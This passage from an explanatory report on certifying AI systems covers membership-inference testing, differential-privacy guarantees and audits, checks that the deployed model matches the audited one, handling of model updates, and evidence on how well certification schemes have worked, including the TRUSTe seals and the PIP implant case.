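The EDPB's opinion on AI models lists several attacks that a supplier might test a model against. In some, the attacker tries to make the model repeat its training data or to reconstruct records from it. Membership inference is used only to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set, but that can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour has HIV.

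A simple version of the test works like this:

1. The supplier randomly sets aside some records before training. These are the non-members, and the records it trains on are the members.
2. The assessor runs the model on both kinds and gives each record a score, such as the model's confidence in the right answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have already seen.
3. The assessor guesses "member" for every record above a chosen score.
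4. The assessor counts the share of members caught (the true-positive rate) and the share of non-members wrongly accused (the false-positive rate).

The random split is important. If the members were loans from 2022 and the non-members loans from 2025, an attack could separate them by year, and the model would appear to leak when it did not.

Suppliers often summarise the result as overall accuracy, where 50% is a coin toss. This can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training set, and can choose between two attacks:

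| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members caught | 55% | 10% |
| Non-members wrongly accused | 45% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of both | 55% | 55% |
| People accused from the list | 45,100 | 199 |
| Accusations that are right | 1.2% | 50% |

Attack A is useless to a blackmailer, while half of the people attack B flags as members are in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2021) therefore argues that testers should report how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is a single false positive, so the assessor needs many thousands of non-members for a stable figure.

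As with worst-case searches, an attack may fail only because it was a poor one, and the EDPB accepts passed tests only as evidence of resistance to the attacks that testers tried. Testing a random sample can also miss people who are identifiable. If the assessor attacks 1,000 randomly chosen members of the training set and identifies none, up to 0.3% of all members could still be identifiable at 95% confidence, which is 3,000 people in a training set of a million. They would probably be unusual, such as the only borrower in a village with a seven-figure loan. The model is anonymous only if these people can't be identified either, but a random sample will seldom include them.

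### A guarantee for every record

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a person from the fact that their data were used. Let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *x* and *x*′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

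P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

Adding or removing one person can therefore make any result at most e^*ε* times as likely, apart from a small allowance *δ*. With *ε* = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with *ε* = 8 it is about 2,981. The table shows what this means for an attacker who tries to find out whether someone was in the training set, if *δ* is zero:

| *ε* | Largest factor | Attacker who was 50% sure can become | Attacker who was 1% sure can become |
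|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% sure | 1.1% sure |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% sure | 2.7% sure |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% sure | 6.9% sure |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% sure | 97% sure |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually less successful. But a supplier that advertises "differential privacy" with *ε* = 8 has proved very little, even if its model leaks nothing.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step, it calculates how each example in a small random batch would change the model, and shrinks any change above a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the sum of these changes, which makes it hard to tell whether any one example contributed.

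Unlike a test, the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because nothing people later do with the finished model can weaken it. However, the supplier may have proved it for each record instead of each person. If the guarantee is *ε* = 0.5 per loan and a customer has 20 loans in the data, *ε* for that customer can be as high as 10, which corresponds to a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats this unit of privacy as an essential part of the claim in its 2025 guidelines on evaluating such guarantees (SP 800-226). A certificate should therefore state *ε*, *δ*, the unit and which stages of training the guarantee covers. The guarantee does not protect data that users type into the model later, and it cannot make unlawful training lawful.

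### Auditing the guarantee

A proof is only as good as the program that carries it out. If a programmer forgets to add the noise at one step, the certificate may promise *ε* = 1 for a model with hardly any protection. An auditor can catch some such mistakes with membership inference, because differential privacy limits how well any attack can do. If *δ* is zero, the true-positive rate can be at most e^*ε* times the false-positive rate, so

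*ε* ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

An attack that correctly identifies 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members implies that *ε* is at least ln(0.10 / 0.01) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. This result would disprove a claim that *ε* = 1, and would be consistent with a claim that *ε* = 8 without confirming it.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. In the classic audit, the auditor trains the model many times with a certain record and many times without it, and guesses each time whether the record was included. Suppose that, with 1,000 runs of each kind, the auditor guesses "included" for 100 runs that had the record and 10 that didn't. Clopper-Pearson intervals, the method described in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), put the true-positive rate at no less than 8.2% and the false-positive rate at no more than 1.8%. At 95% confidence, the auditor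 can claim only that *ε* is at least about 1.5. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would raise this to about 2.0.

Few suppliers will train a large model 2,000 times for an auditor. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to use a single run:

1. The auditor picks a number of test records, known as canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set.
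2. The supplier trains the model once, on the chosen canaries and all its other data.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses. If *δ* is zero, they should be no more numerous than if each guess had a chance of e^*ε* / (e^*ε* + 1) of being right. The lower bound is the largest *ε* that the count rules out at 95% confidence.

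If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the plain estimate is ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, and the lower bound after allowing for luck is about 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with a proven limit of *ε* = 4. With access to the model's internal values throughout training, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The real *ε* lies between 1.8 and 4, unless the proof or the code contains an error that the audit did not detect.

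Later work has shown that the audit itself can cause the gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger attack on similar image classifiers and raised the lower bounds, in some cases threefold. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that single-run bounds are valid, but for some training procedures they seem to stay below the true value however large the test is.

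The number of guesses also limits how high an *ε* an audit can show, as *UniAud* (2025) notes. An auditor who makes 100 guesses and gets them all right can show only that *ε* is at least 3.5. Showing that it is at least 8 would take about 8,900 guesses, all correct. A supplier could therefore get a low number by paying for a small audit with a weak attack. A certifier should never print "measured *ε* = 1.8", because the audit found only a minimum. The certifier should report it as a minimum, alongside the proven maximum, the number of guesses and the type of attack.

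### Which models have a guarantee, and what it costs

Deployed models with such a guarantee are probably a small minority, though nobody seems to have a full count. Google's are the best documented. By 2023 the company had put more than twenty small language models with differential privacy into its phone keyboard, Gboard. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a general language model with a billion parameters and a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2. That guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose writing fills many passages of the training data has weaker protection than *ε* ≤ 2.

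Differential privacy lowers accuracy considerably. Google found VaultGemma about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, De, Berrada and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy in 2022 with *ε* = 8 and no other training data, while ordinary training of similar networks gives about 95%. Developers can narrow the gap by starting from a model trained on public data and applying differential privacy only when they train it on the private records. The guarantee then covers only the private records, but "public" data from the internet can also include personal data.

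The loss of accuracy is also likely to be uneven. The noise that hides one person's record also hides features that only a few people share, so a fracture tool trained this way may do nearly as well as before on broken wrists but much worse on a fracture that appears in 20 of its 100,000 training images. As with a compressed model, the assessor should test the version that carries the guarantee and measure its accuracy separately for each type of fracture.

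## Carrying out the assessment, deciding and renewing

Even with good requirements and tests, an assessment can go wrong. The auditors may see too little of the system, or they may test a different version from the one customers use. A certificate that was accurate when issued may also be out of date after the system's next update.

### From application to certificate

Suppose a supplier wants an outside body to certify its loan scorer. The work usually goes like this:

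1. The supplier applies, naming the version, the intended use and the boundary of the system.
2. The auditors review the documents for gaps and contradictions, such as a test report on an older version.
3. They test the system on cases they have chosen.
4. They write up their findings, giving the requirement, the evidence and the seriousness of each problem.
5. The supplier corrects the problems, and the auditors check the corrections.
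6. Someone who took no part in the audit reads the file and decides.
7. The certification body issues the certificate, or refuses and gives its reasons.
8. Auditors return at intervals for surveillance, and the body reassesses the system before renewing the certificate.

A European standard on this process, prEN 18285, is in preparation. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, it covers the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement of the AI Act, and the division of work between provider and assessor.

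Forster and colleagues explain that in the ZHAW and CertX scheme, the applicant makes the first risk assessment and the certifier verifies it. The certifier has to check it carefully, because a lower risk rating leads to a less rigorous assessment.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page says that a provider whose biometric system needs assessment by a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder to apply to several and keep the most favourable result. However, a provider that changes its system slightly after a refusal could still argue that its next application is a different one.

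If the auditors find that the scorer wrongly rejected 30 self-employed applicants, the supplier could add a rule that fixes little beyond those 30 cases. The auditors should therefore retest the corrected scorer with new self-employed applicants, and also with employees, whose results the correction may have made worse. The auditors can explain what is wrong but should not design the correction, because they would later be judging their own work.

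ISO's standards for certification bodies require the separate decision in step 6. An auditor who has worked with the supplier's staff for weeks may want them to succeed, and a reviewer who took no part in the audit can ask why a serious finding became a minor one. But the reviewer sees only the audit file and will not easily notice a test that the auditors forgot.

Under Annex VII, the certificate must identify the system and state the conclusions of the assessment and any conditions for validity. The notified body must then audit the provider's quality management periodically, but it is allowed, not required, to test the certified system again. It could therefore leave a certificate in force for years while checking only procedures and records. A buyer should ask when anyone last tested the system itself.

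### What auditors learn from each kind of access

| Access | What auditors can find out | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the supplier decided, tested and recorded | Badly run tests, and weaknesses that nobody measured |
| Queries to the running system | Error rates on the auditors' own cases, consistency, and often confidence | Rare failures, and test cases that the model has already seen in training |
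| The model and its data | Overlap between training and test data, missing groups, and weak points that are hard to find from outside | How people use the results |

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming because they work quickly and on several projects at once. An audit based only on documents may therefore rely on poor records. Autischer and colleagues found that Fraunhofer's catalogue contains no direct instruction to examine code. This helps suppliers protect trade secrets, but an assessor who follows the catalogue strictly could miss a fault that is obvious in the code.

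Auditors can measure ordinary accuracy with queries alone, so Annex VII reasonably makes access to the model's parameters a last resort. The rule is less suitable for worst-case searches, which work much better with access to the model's internals. As a practical compromise, auditors can run their own programs on the supplier's computers and take away only the results.

### Making sure the tested system is the one in use

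An auditor who sends queries to a supplier's test account sees only the answers. The supplier could produce them with a more expensive model than the one it sells, or have staff correct them first. The test and live systems can also differ without any intent to deceive, for example if the test server runs at a higher numerical precision.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

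One protection is a version fingerprint, a checksum of everything that affects the answers, including the model file, the instructions and the settings. The auditor calculates it and later repeats the calculation on the live server. A match shows that the right files are on the server, but not that they produced the answers. A supplier that rents its model has no model file to check, so the auditor has to rely on the version name the model's owner reports.

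In a surprise sample, the auditor sends invoices to the live service through an ordinary customer's account and compares the results with those from a sealed copy of the audited version. Suppose two runs of the same version disagree on 2% of invoices, while a cheaper version disagrees with the audited one on 10%. If the auditor sends 100 invoices and flags the service when six or more results disagree, they will detect the cheaper version about 94% of the time and wrongly flag an honest supplier less than 2% of the time.

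Comparing accuracy alone is less efficient. If the audited version gets 95% right and the cheaper one 90%, the auditor needs about 170 invoices to catch the switch four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Either test fails if the supplier can recognise the auditor's invoices. To avoid this, the auditor could ask the bank for entries it received last month and run the same invoices through the sealed copy.

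Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest evidence that a particular model produced an answer. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters. However, proofs are slow to generate. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That may be acceptable for a few random checks but not for every invoice. A faster option is a secure chip that signs a statement of which files it has loaded, though the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker.

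Even when suppliers are honest, it can be unclear whether evidence about one copy of a system applies to another. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) points out that the AI Act has no test for when two stand-alone systems count as the same. In one example, a vendor offers face-recognition systems to two airports. The systems have the same underlying models and accuracy, but one is faster and the vendor charges much more for it. Ferrario would call them the same if they have the same purpose, must meet the same requirements and meet them equally well, so the difference in speed matters only if speed is one of the requirements.

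### An emotion-recognition system that passed

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried twice to certify software that recognises emotions, and they published enough detail for readers to judge the result. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film about a riot changes according to the viewer's facial expression. A webcam photographs the viewer, and a model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise.

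Autischer and colleagues made the first attempt in 2025, working from public code and documents with some help from the former lead developer. Using Fraunhofer's catalogue, they rated the risk as medium for fairness, reliability, autonomy and control, and data protection, and low for transparency and for safety and security. They then examined only reliability and fairness. They judged that reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation, but that fairness would first need major improvements because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how. The development team had moved on, so nobody could make the corrections.

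For the second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the model so that they could correct it themselves. Their baseline, intended to behave like the original, was right on 53.88% of the validation images, compared with about 25% for guessing among four emotions. But its average confidence was only about 27%, so it rated all four emotions as almost equally likely. The original's documentation reported its accuracy and the kinds of mistakes it made, so the researchers found this problem only when they ran a model.

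They concluded that the baseline was not dependable, but its low confidence may result partly from how they trained it. Training rewarded the model for getting the proportions between its four outputs right, whatever their size, while confidence usually depends on their size. Multiplying all the outputs by ten would raise the confidence without changing any answers. The baseline's confidence figures were clearly useless, but that is weak evidence about its answers, which were right twice as often as guesses.

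The researchers then built a larger network, added a third set of photographs and used software to label each face by sex, race and age. These are the results for the new system:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 68.19%, against a pass mark of 60% |
| Accuracy for women and men | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | 45.61% |
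| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They acknowledged that they had assessed their own work and had left out other dimensions for lack of time. Two of the omitted dimensions (data protection, and autonomy and control) also carried medium risk, so the catalogue requires assessing them too. Data protection seems an especially important omission for a system that films people's faces.

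They also set the pass marks themselves and do not explain where the 60% came from. With a pass mark of 70%, the system would have failed. A wrong answer in an art installation only sends the film in the wrong direction, so 60% may be reasonable, but someone should have justified it before the test. They set no limit for the racial gap and call 7.85 points acceptable. The real gap may be larger, because the labelling software sometimes puts a face in the wrong group, which tends to make the groups' results look more alike.

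The researchers write that the gaps in accuracy were acceptable in all the categories they tested, but the result for older people contradicts this. Accuracy for people aged 70 or over was 45.61%, at least 22 points lower than for younger people and below the 60% pass mark. The smallest group that would give exactly this figure is 57 images with 26 correct answers. If the group was that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 59%, so even its upper end is below the pass mark.

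They left this uncorrected because they found no more training images of older people and because older people are not the installation's main audience. These would be good reasons for a narrower certificate that excludes people aged 70 or over, with a notice at the entrance, but not for an unrestricted pass.

The rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% may not be an improvement either. The paper does not specify which images the 78.7% comes from. If it comes from the test images, the model is on average 10.5 points more confident than it should be, and its calibration error is at least that large. But the model's accuracy on its training images was almost the same, 78.75%, so the confidence figure may come from those. It would then be weak evidence of the model's confidence on new faces. An outside assessor would have to calculate accuracy and confidence on the same test images.

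The comparison with the baseline has similar problems. The 53.88% and the 68.19% come from different sets of images, so easier photographs may account for part of the improvement. The baseline has about 1,700 trainable parameters, while the documentation for the original lists 15,640, so the baseline's results may not apply to the model in the installation. The new system is probably better, and the catalogue prompted the researchers to collect fairness data that had not existed before, but an outside body should not certify the system on this evidence.

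Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers selling emotion recognition systems in the EU will also need a notified body to assess them, as with other biometric systems, unless the missing standards have been published and the provider has followed them. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

### How long a certificate lasts, and what ends it sooner

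According to Springlex's *Article 44 Certificates*, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for Annex III uses such as biometrics. The body can extend it for further periods after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. If a provider assesses its own loan scorer, there is no such certificate to expire. The provider must keep monitoring the system, but only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

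A change is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tests this definition on a retailer's hiring tool, which the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Schnurr expects the first change below to count as substantial and leaves the others open, but the definition suggests these answers:

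| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Yes, unless the assessment covered these uses |
| The retailer uses it for all its jobs | Probably, because the assessment covered a narrower purpose |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Only if the assessment did not foresee this and the results affect compliance |
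| The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Probably not, if the vendor's assessment covered that setting |
| The vendor replaces the language model underneath | Yes, if the assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance |

A provider with a notified body must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses itself also judges its own changes, and it saves money if it classifies them as minor.

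Schnurr notes that providers can also influence the answer from the start by choosing how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan for "regular model improvements", for example, would cover almost any change. An assessor should accept a planned change only if the provider describes it precisely and says which tests the new version must pass.

The FDA already asks for this detail in the plans it agrees with medical device manufacturers. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency a legal basis for approving these plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the intended modifications, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again. For the fracture tool, a plan might allow retraining on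 images from new X-ray machines, with fixed limits for missed fractures and false alarms. An update that exceeds either limit would fall outside the plan.

Even a detailed plan can let performance decline gradually. Suppose the plan allows any update that misses at most one percentage point more fractures than the previous version. A tool that initially misses 1% of fractures could get worse by 0.9 points in each of five updates and end up missing 5.5%, even though every update passed. The plan should therefore compare each update with the version first approved.

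Ferrario uses a theory of how artefacts keep their identity to answer the more general question of when an updated system is still the same one. On this theory, a system stays the same if it keeps its function, the requirements it must meet and the level at which it meets them. For example, an emergency department uses AI to sort patients by urgency. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it for about a month, adds fairness rules and introduces a new kind of explanation. Unless the provider had planned these changes, Ferrario considers the result a different system because it now has to meet different requirements, even though its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed.

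This gives auditors a clear question to ask, but it can put providers at a disadvantage for improving their systems, since adding a safeguard may require a new assessment while changing nothing does not. The third condition is also too strict if taken literally, because measured performance always varies a little. Ferrario therefore suggests combining the measurements into a few broad levels and considering reassessment when the system drops to a lower one. Since a combined score can hide a sharp drop on one requirement, auditors would do better to keep a separate minimum for each requirement and use Ferrario's checklist for the records, which include version identifiers and the events that require a new check.

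### When a supplier updates the underlying model

When the company that rents out the model behind the invoice agent announces a new version, the agent supplier's existing test results apply only to the old model, even if the supplier hasn't changed its own code. The supplier's contract with that company should already give it the right to advance notice and to keep using the old version for a while.

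EU law now requires part of this for high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the provider and the companies that supply its models or other components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendment does not set a notice period, so the contract should set one.

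The agent's supplier should then keep the old model in service while it tests the new one on fresh invoices. The new model has to meet the original pass marks for each kind of document, and the supplier has to recheck the model's confidence figures. The supplier should send the results to the certifier before switching, and the certifier should decide how much to reassess.

The supplier also has to find out who uses the agent's results. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward. If an update makes the first system more accurate and moves 50 in every 1,000 patients from high to low risk, those patients get less sensitive alarms, although nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new estimates. The hospital should test both systems together before it accepts the update.

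If the old model disappears before the tests are finished, the certifier should suspend the claims that depend on it. The small, repeatable checks that Lupo and colleagues propose would make this easier, because each check is linked to the claim it supports. The certifier could suspend the claim that the agent gets at most 2% of ordinary invoices wrong without suspending the claim about deleting old records. Until the new results arrive, the bank would have to go back to checking the agent's entries.

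## Whether certificates have earned trust: incentives, past failures and effects on buyers

A bank with its own specialists can ask for test results, version numbers and retest dates, but most buyers see only a seal on a website. Whether they should rely on the seal depends on which sellers seek certification, how strict the auditors are and what buyers think the seal means.

### Online privacy seals and the sites that bought them

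In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals to show that they treated visitors' data well. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman looked up about half a million of the most visited websites in the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave every sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

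| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A seal is most useful to sellers whom customers would otherwise distrust, so if it is easy to get, the worst sellers have the strongest reason to apply.

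The gap narrowed but remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. It also seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman applied current ratings to past members, so this shows a change in who belonged, not in how members behaved. Respected early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a reputation that dubious sites could later benefit from by joining. Well-known companies were also among the first to get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but their reputations are weak evidence about the companies that will hold them in 2030.

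TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which did not forbid a site from sending its members hundreds of emails a week. The study therefore shows that the rules missed what visitors cared about, not that certified sites broke them. Enforcement was also weak. After 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, TRUSTe had not required any member site to change anything.

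Edelman attributes BBBOnLine's better result to its closer examination of applicants. That is plausible, but three bad sites out of 287 are too few to prove it. A group of 287 ordinary sites would contain about seven bad ones on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time. The programme attracted few members and later closed to new applicants.

The question is still open for AI systems. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) found 24 trust marks among 938 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their description of what the marks cover cannot show whether systems with a mark are better than those without one. A study like Edelman's would have to test many products. If 5% of uncertified agents and 2.5% of certified ones had a serious fault, researchers would need to test about 900 of each for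 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many AI certificates cover organisations rather than individual products, so researchers would also have to decide which of a holder's products to test.

### An auditor paid by its client: the PIP breast implants

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules when it earns money from each certificate and nothing from a rejection. Charging for the audit regardless of the outcome removes part of this conflict of interest, but a client that fails can still switch to a more lenient competitor, and the certifier then loses the fees for surveillance and renewal.

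An auditor who does not intend to be lenient may still see no reason to look beyond the client's papers. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold around a million substandard breast implants between 2001 and 2010, using industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the implants.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP hid every trace of the undeclared gel and gave the auditors extensive documents about the declared one. It adds that the law required a notified body to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test implants. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud.

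In February 2021 an appeal court nevertheless found the certifier liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought it should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. According to the court's notice, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), 13,456 claimants succeeded and 6,205 were rejected because their papers did not establish that they had the certified model. At the €3,000 per successful claimant that DW reports, the total is about €40 million.

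Other courts had disagreed. A commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, which meant that hundreds of women might have to repay their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

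In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but that they must act if there is evidence that a device may not comply. The dispute therefore depends largely on what the auditors should have noticed.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation decided four more appeals. TÜV Rheinland emphasises that the court quashed earlier judgments in whole or in part and sent the matter to Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports the same decisions as final confirmation that the certifier had failed in its duties. Both accounts may be right, because a court can uphold a finding of fault while quashing other parts of a judgment.

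In January 2024 another court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite rulings by the Cour de cassation from January and June of that year. Under these rulings, a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

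An auditor of AI can use the same arithmetic that would have exposed PIP. Suppose a supplier says its agent processed a million invoices with the certified model, which it rents, at about 5,000 tokens each. The model owner's bills should then show about five billion tokens. If they show two billion, something else probably processed most of the invoices.

### Remedies and their costs

Accreditation is the usual answer to doubts about certifiers, but TÜV Rheinland already had official status as a notified body. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, also warns that overly strict entry rules could exclude start-ups with better methods.

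Liability gives certifiers a direct reason to inspect more carefully. Edelman suggested making seal issuers liable. At the time, issuers used their terms to tell users not to rely on the seals or to disclaim responsibility for them. The law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* notes that patients and distributors may be able to claim against the certifier, and that the manufacturer's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

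Liability could be expensive for certifiers. If a certifier charges €20,000 for an audit and has a one in 1,000 chance of facing a €40 million judgment, its expected damages are €40,000, twice the fee. It can check more carefully, charge far more or stop certifying risky products. Some certifiers would surely stop, and the EU already has too few bodies that can assess AI.

Assigning auditors addresses the conflict of interest itself, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it works. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants. About half were randomly assigned auditors who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that some of their measurements would be repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that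 a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from random assignment. Auditing an AI system also requires more specialised knowledge than measuring smoke, and a randomly chosen auditor may not have it. Somebody must run the fund, and companies must not be able to opt out of it, so random assignment suits legally required audits better than voluntary labels.

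Published reports let outsiders see whether an auditor was lenient. But Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a company that documents its weaknesses gives useful information to regulators, competitors and people who may sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids this risk. Requiring every certificate holder to publish would remove this disadvantage among certificate holders, but uncertified rivals could still stay silent.

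Surprise checks are probably the best value for money. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Auditors can check an AI service without warning even more cheaply, by buying answers through an ordinary customer account.

### Finding competent auditors: the British plan

An honest auditor also has to understand the system. The UK's AI-checking industry had 524 companies, about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the quality of their work is unclear. Certificates of competence in the field existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

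The department considered certifying the people who check AI systems, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people. Standards for methods were too new, and a certificate for them might suggest that experts agreed when they did not. Certifying methods could also be slow and expensive. Security products, for example, take six months to a year on average to be certified under the Common Criteria scheme. Accrediting firms would have to wait for more standards. The department left certification of AI products out of the plan.

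Certifying individual auditors first is sensible if the main problem is a lack of skill, but it does little about the conflict of interest, because a certified auditor still depends on the client's fee. The department also thought it too early for a regulated professional body, so for now nobody could strike off an auditor who approves everything.

The government has since invested £10.5 million in a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information auditors need from developers (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium for an initial year. Its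 members include UKAS and BSI, which itself sells AI certificates.

By September the consortium was working on all three tasks, but *One year on* (2026), by the industry association techUK, still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the sector's problems. British buyers who want a qualified AI auditor therefore still have to judge each auditor's training and experience individually.

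### What labels do to readers

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to represent the Swiss population. People reported more trust in AI and more willingness to use it when it had a label, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about data protection, but concerns about how well a model performs were harder for a label to address.

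The survey respondents judged described situations, so their answers cannot show whether their extra trust was deserved. A label that raises trust in good and bad systems alike does harm. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a label could improve people's choice of system without making them delegate more often, so what people say about trust may poorly predict what they will do.

Consumers' responses to a certificate also depend on who issues it. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, ran an online experiment covering four areas of AI decision-making. Consumers approved most of government certifiers, followed by non-profit and then commercial ones. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In Seal We Trust?*, found that seals had no general effect on trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution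 behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least.

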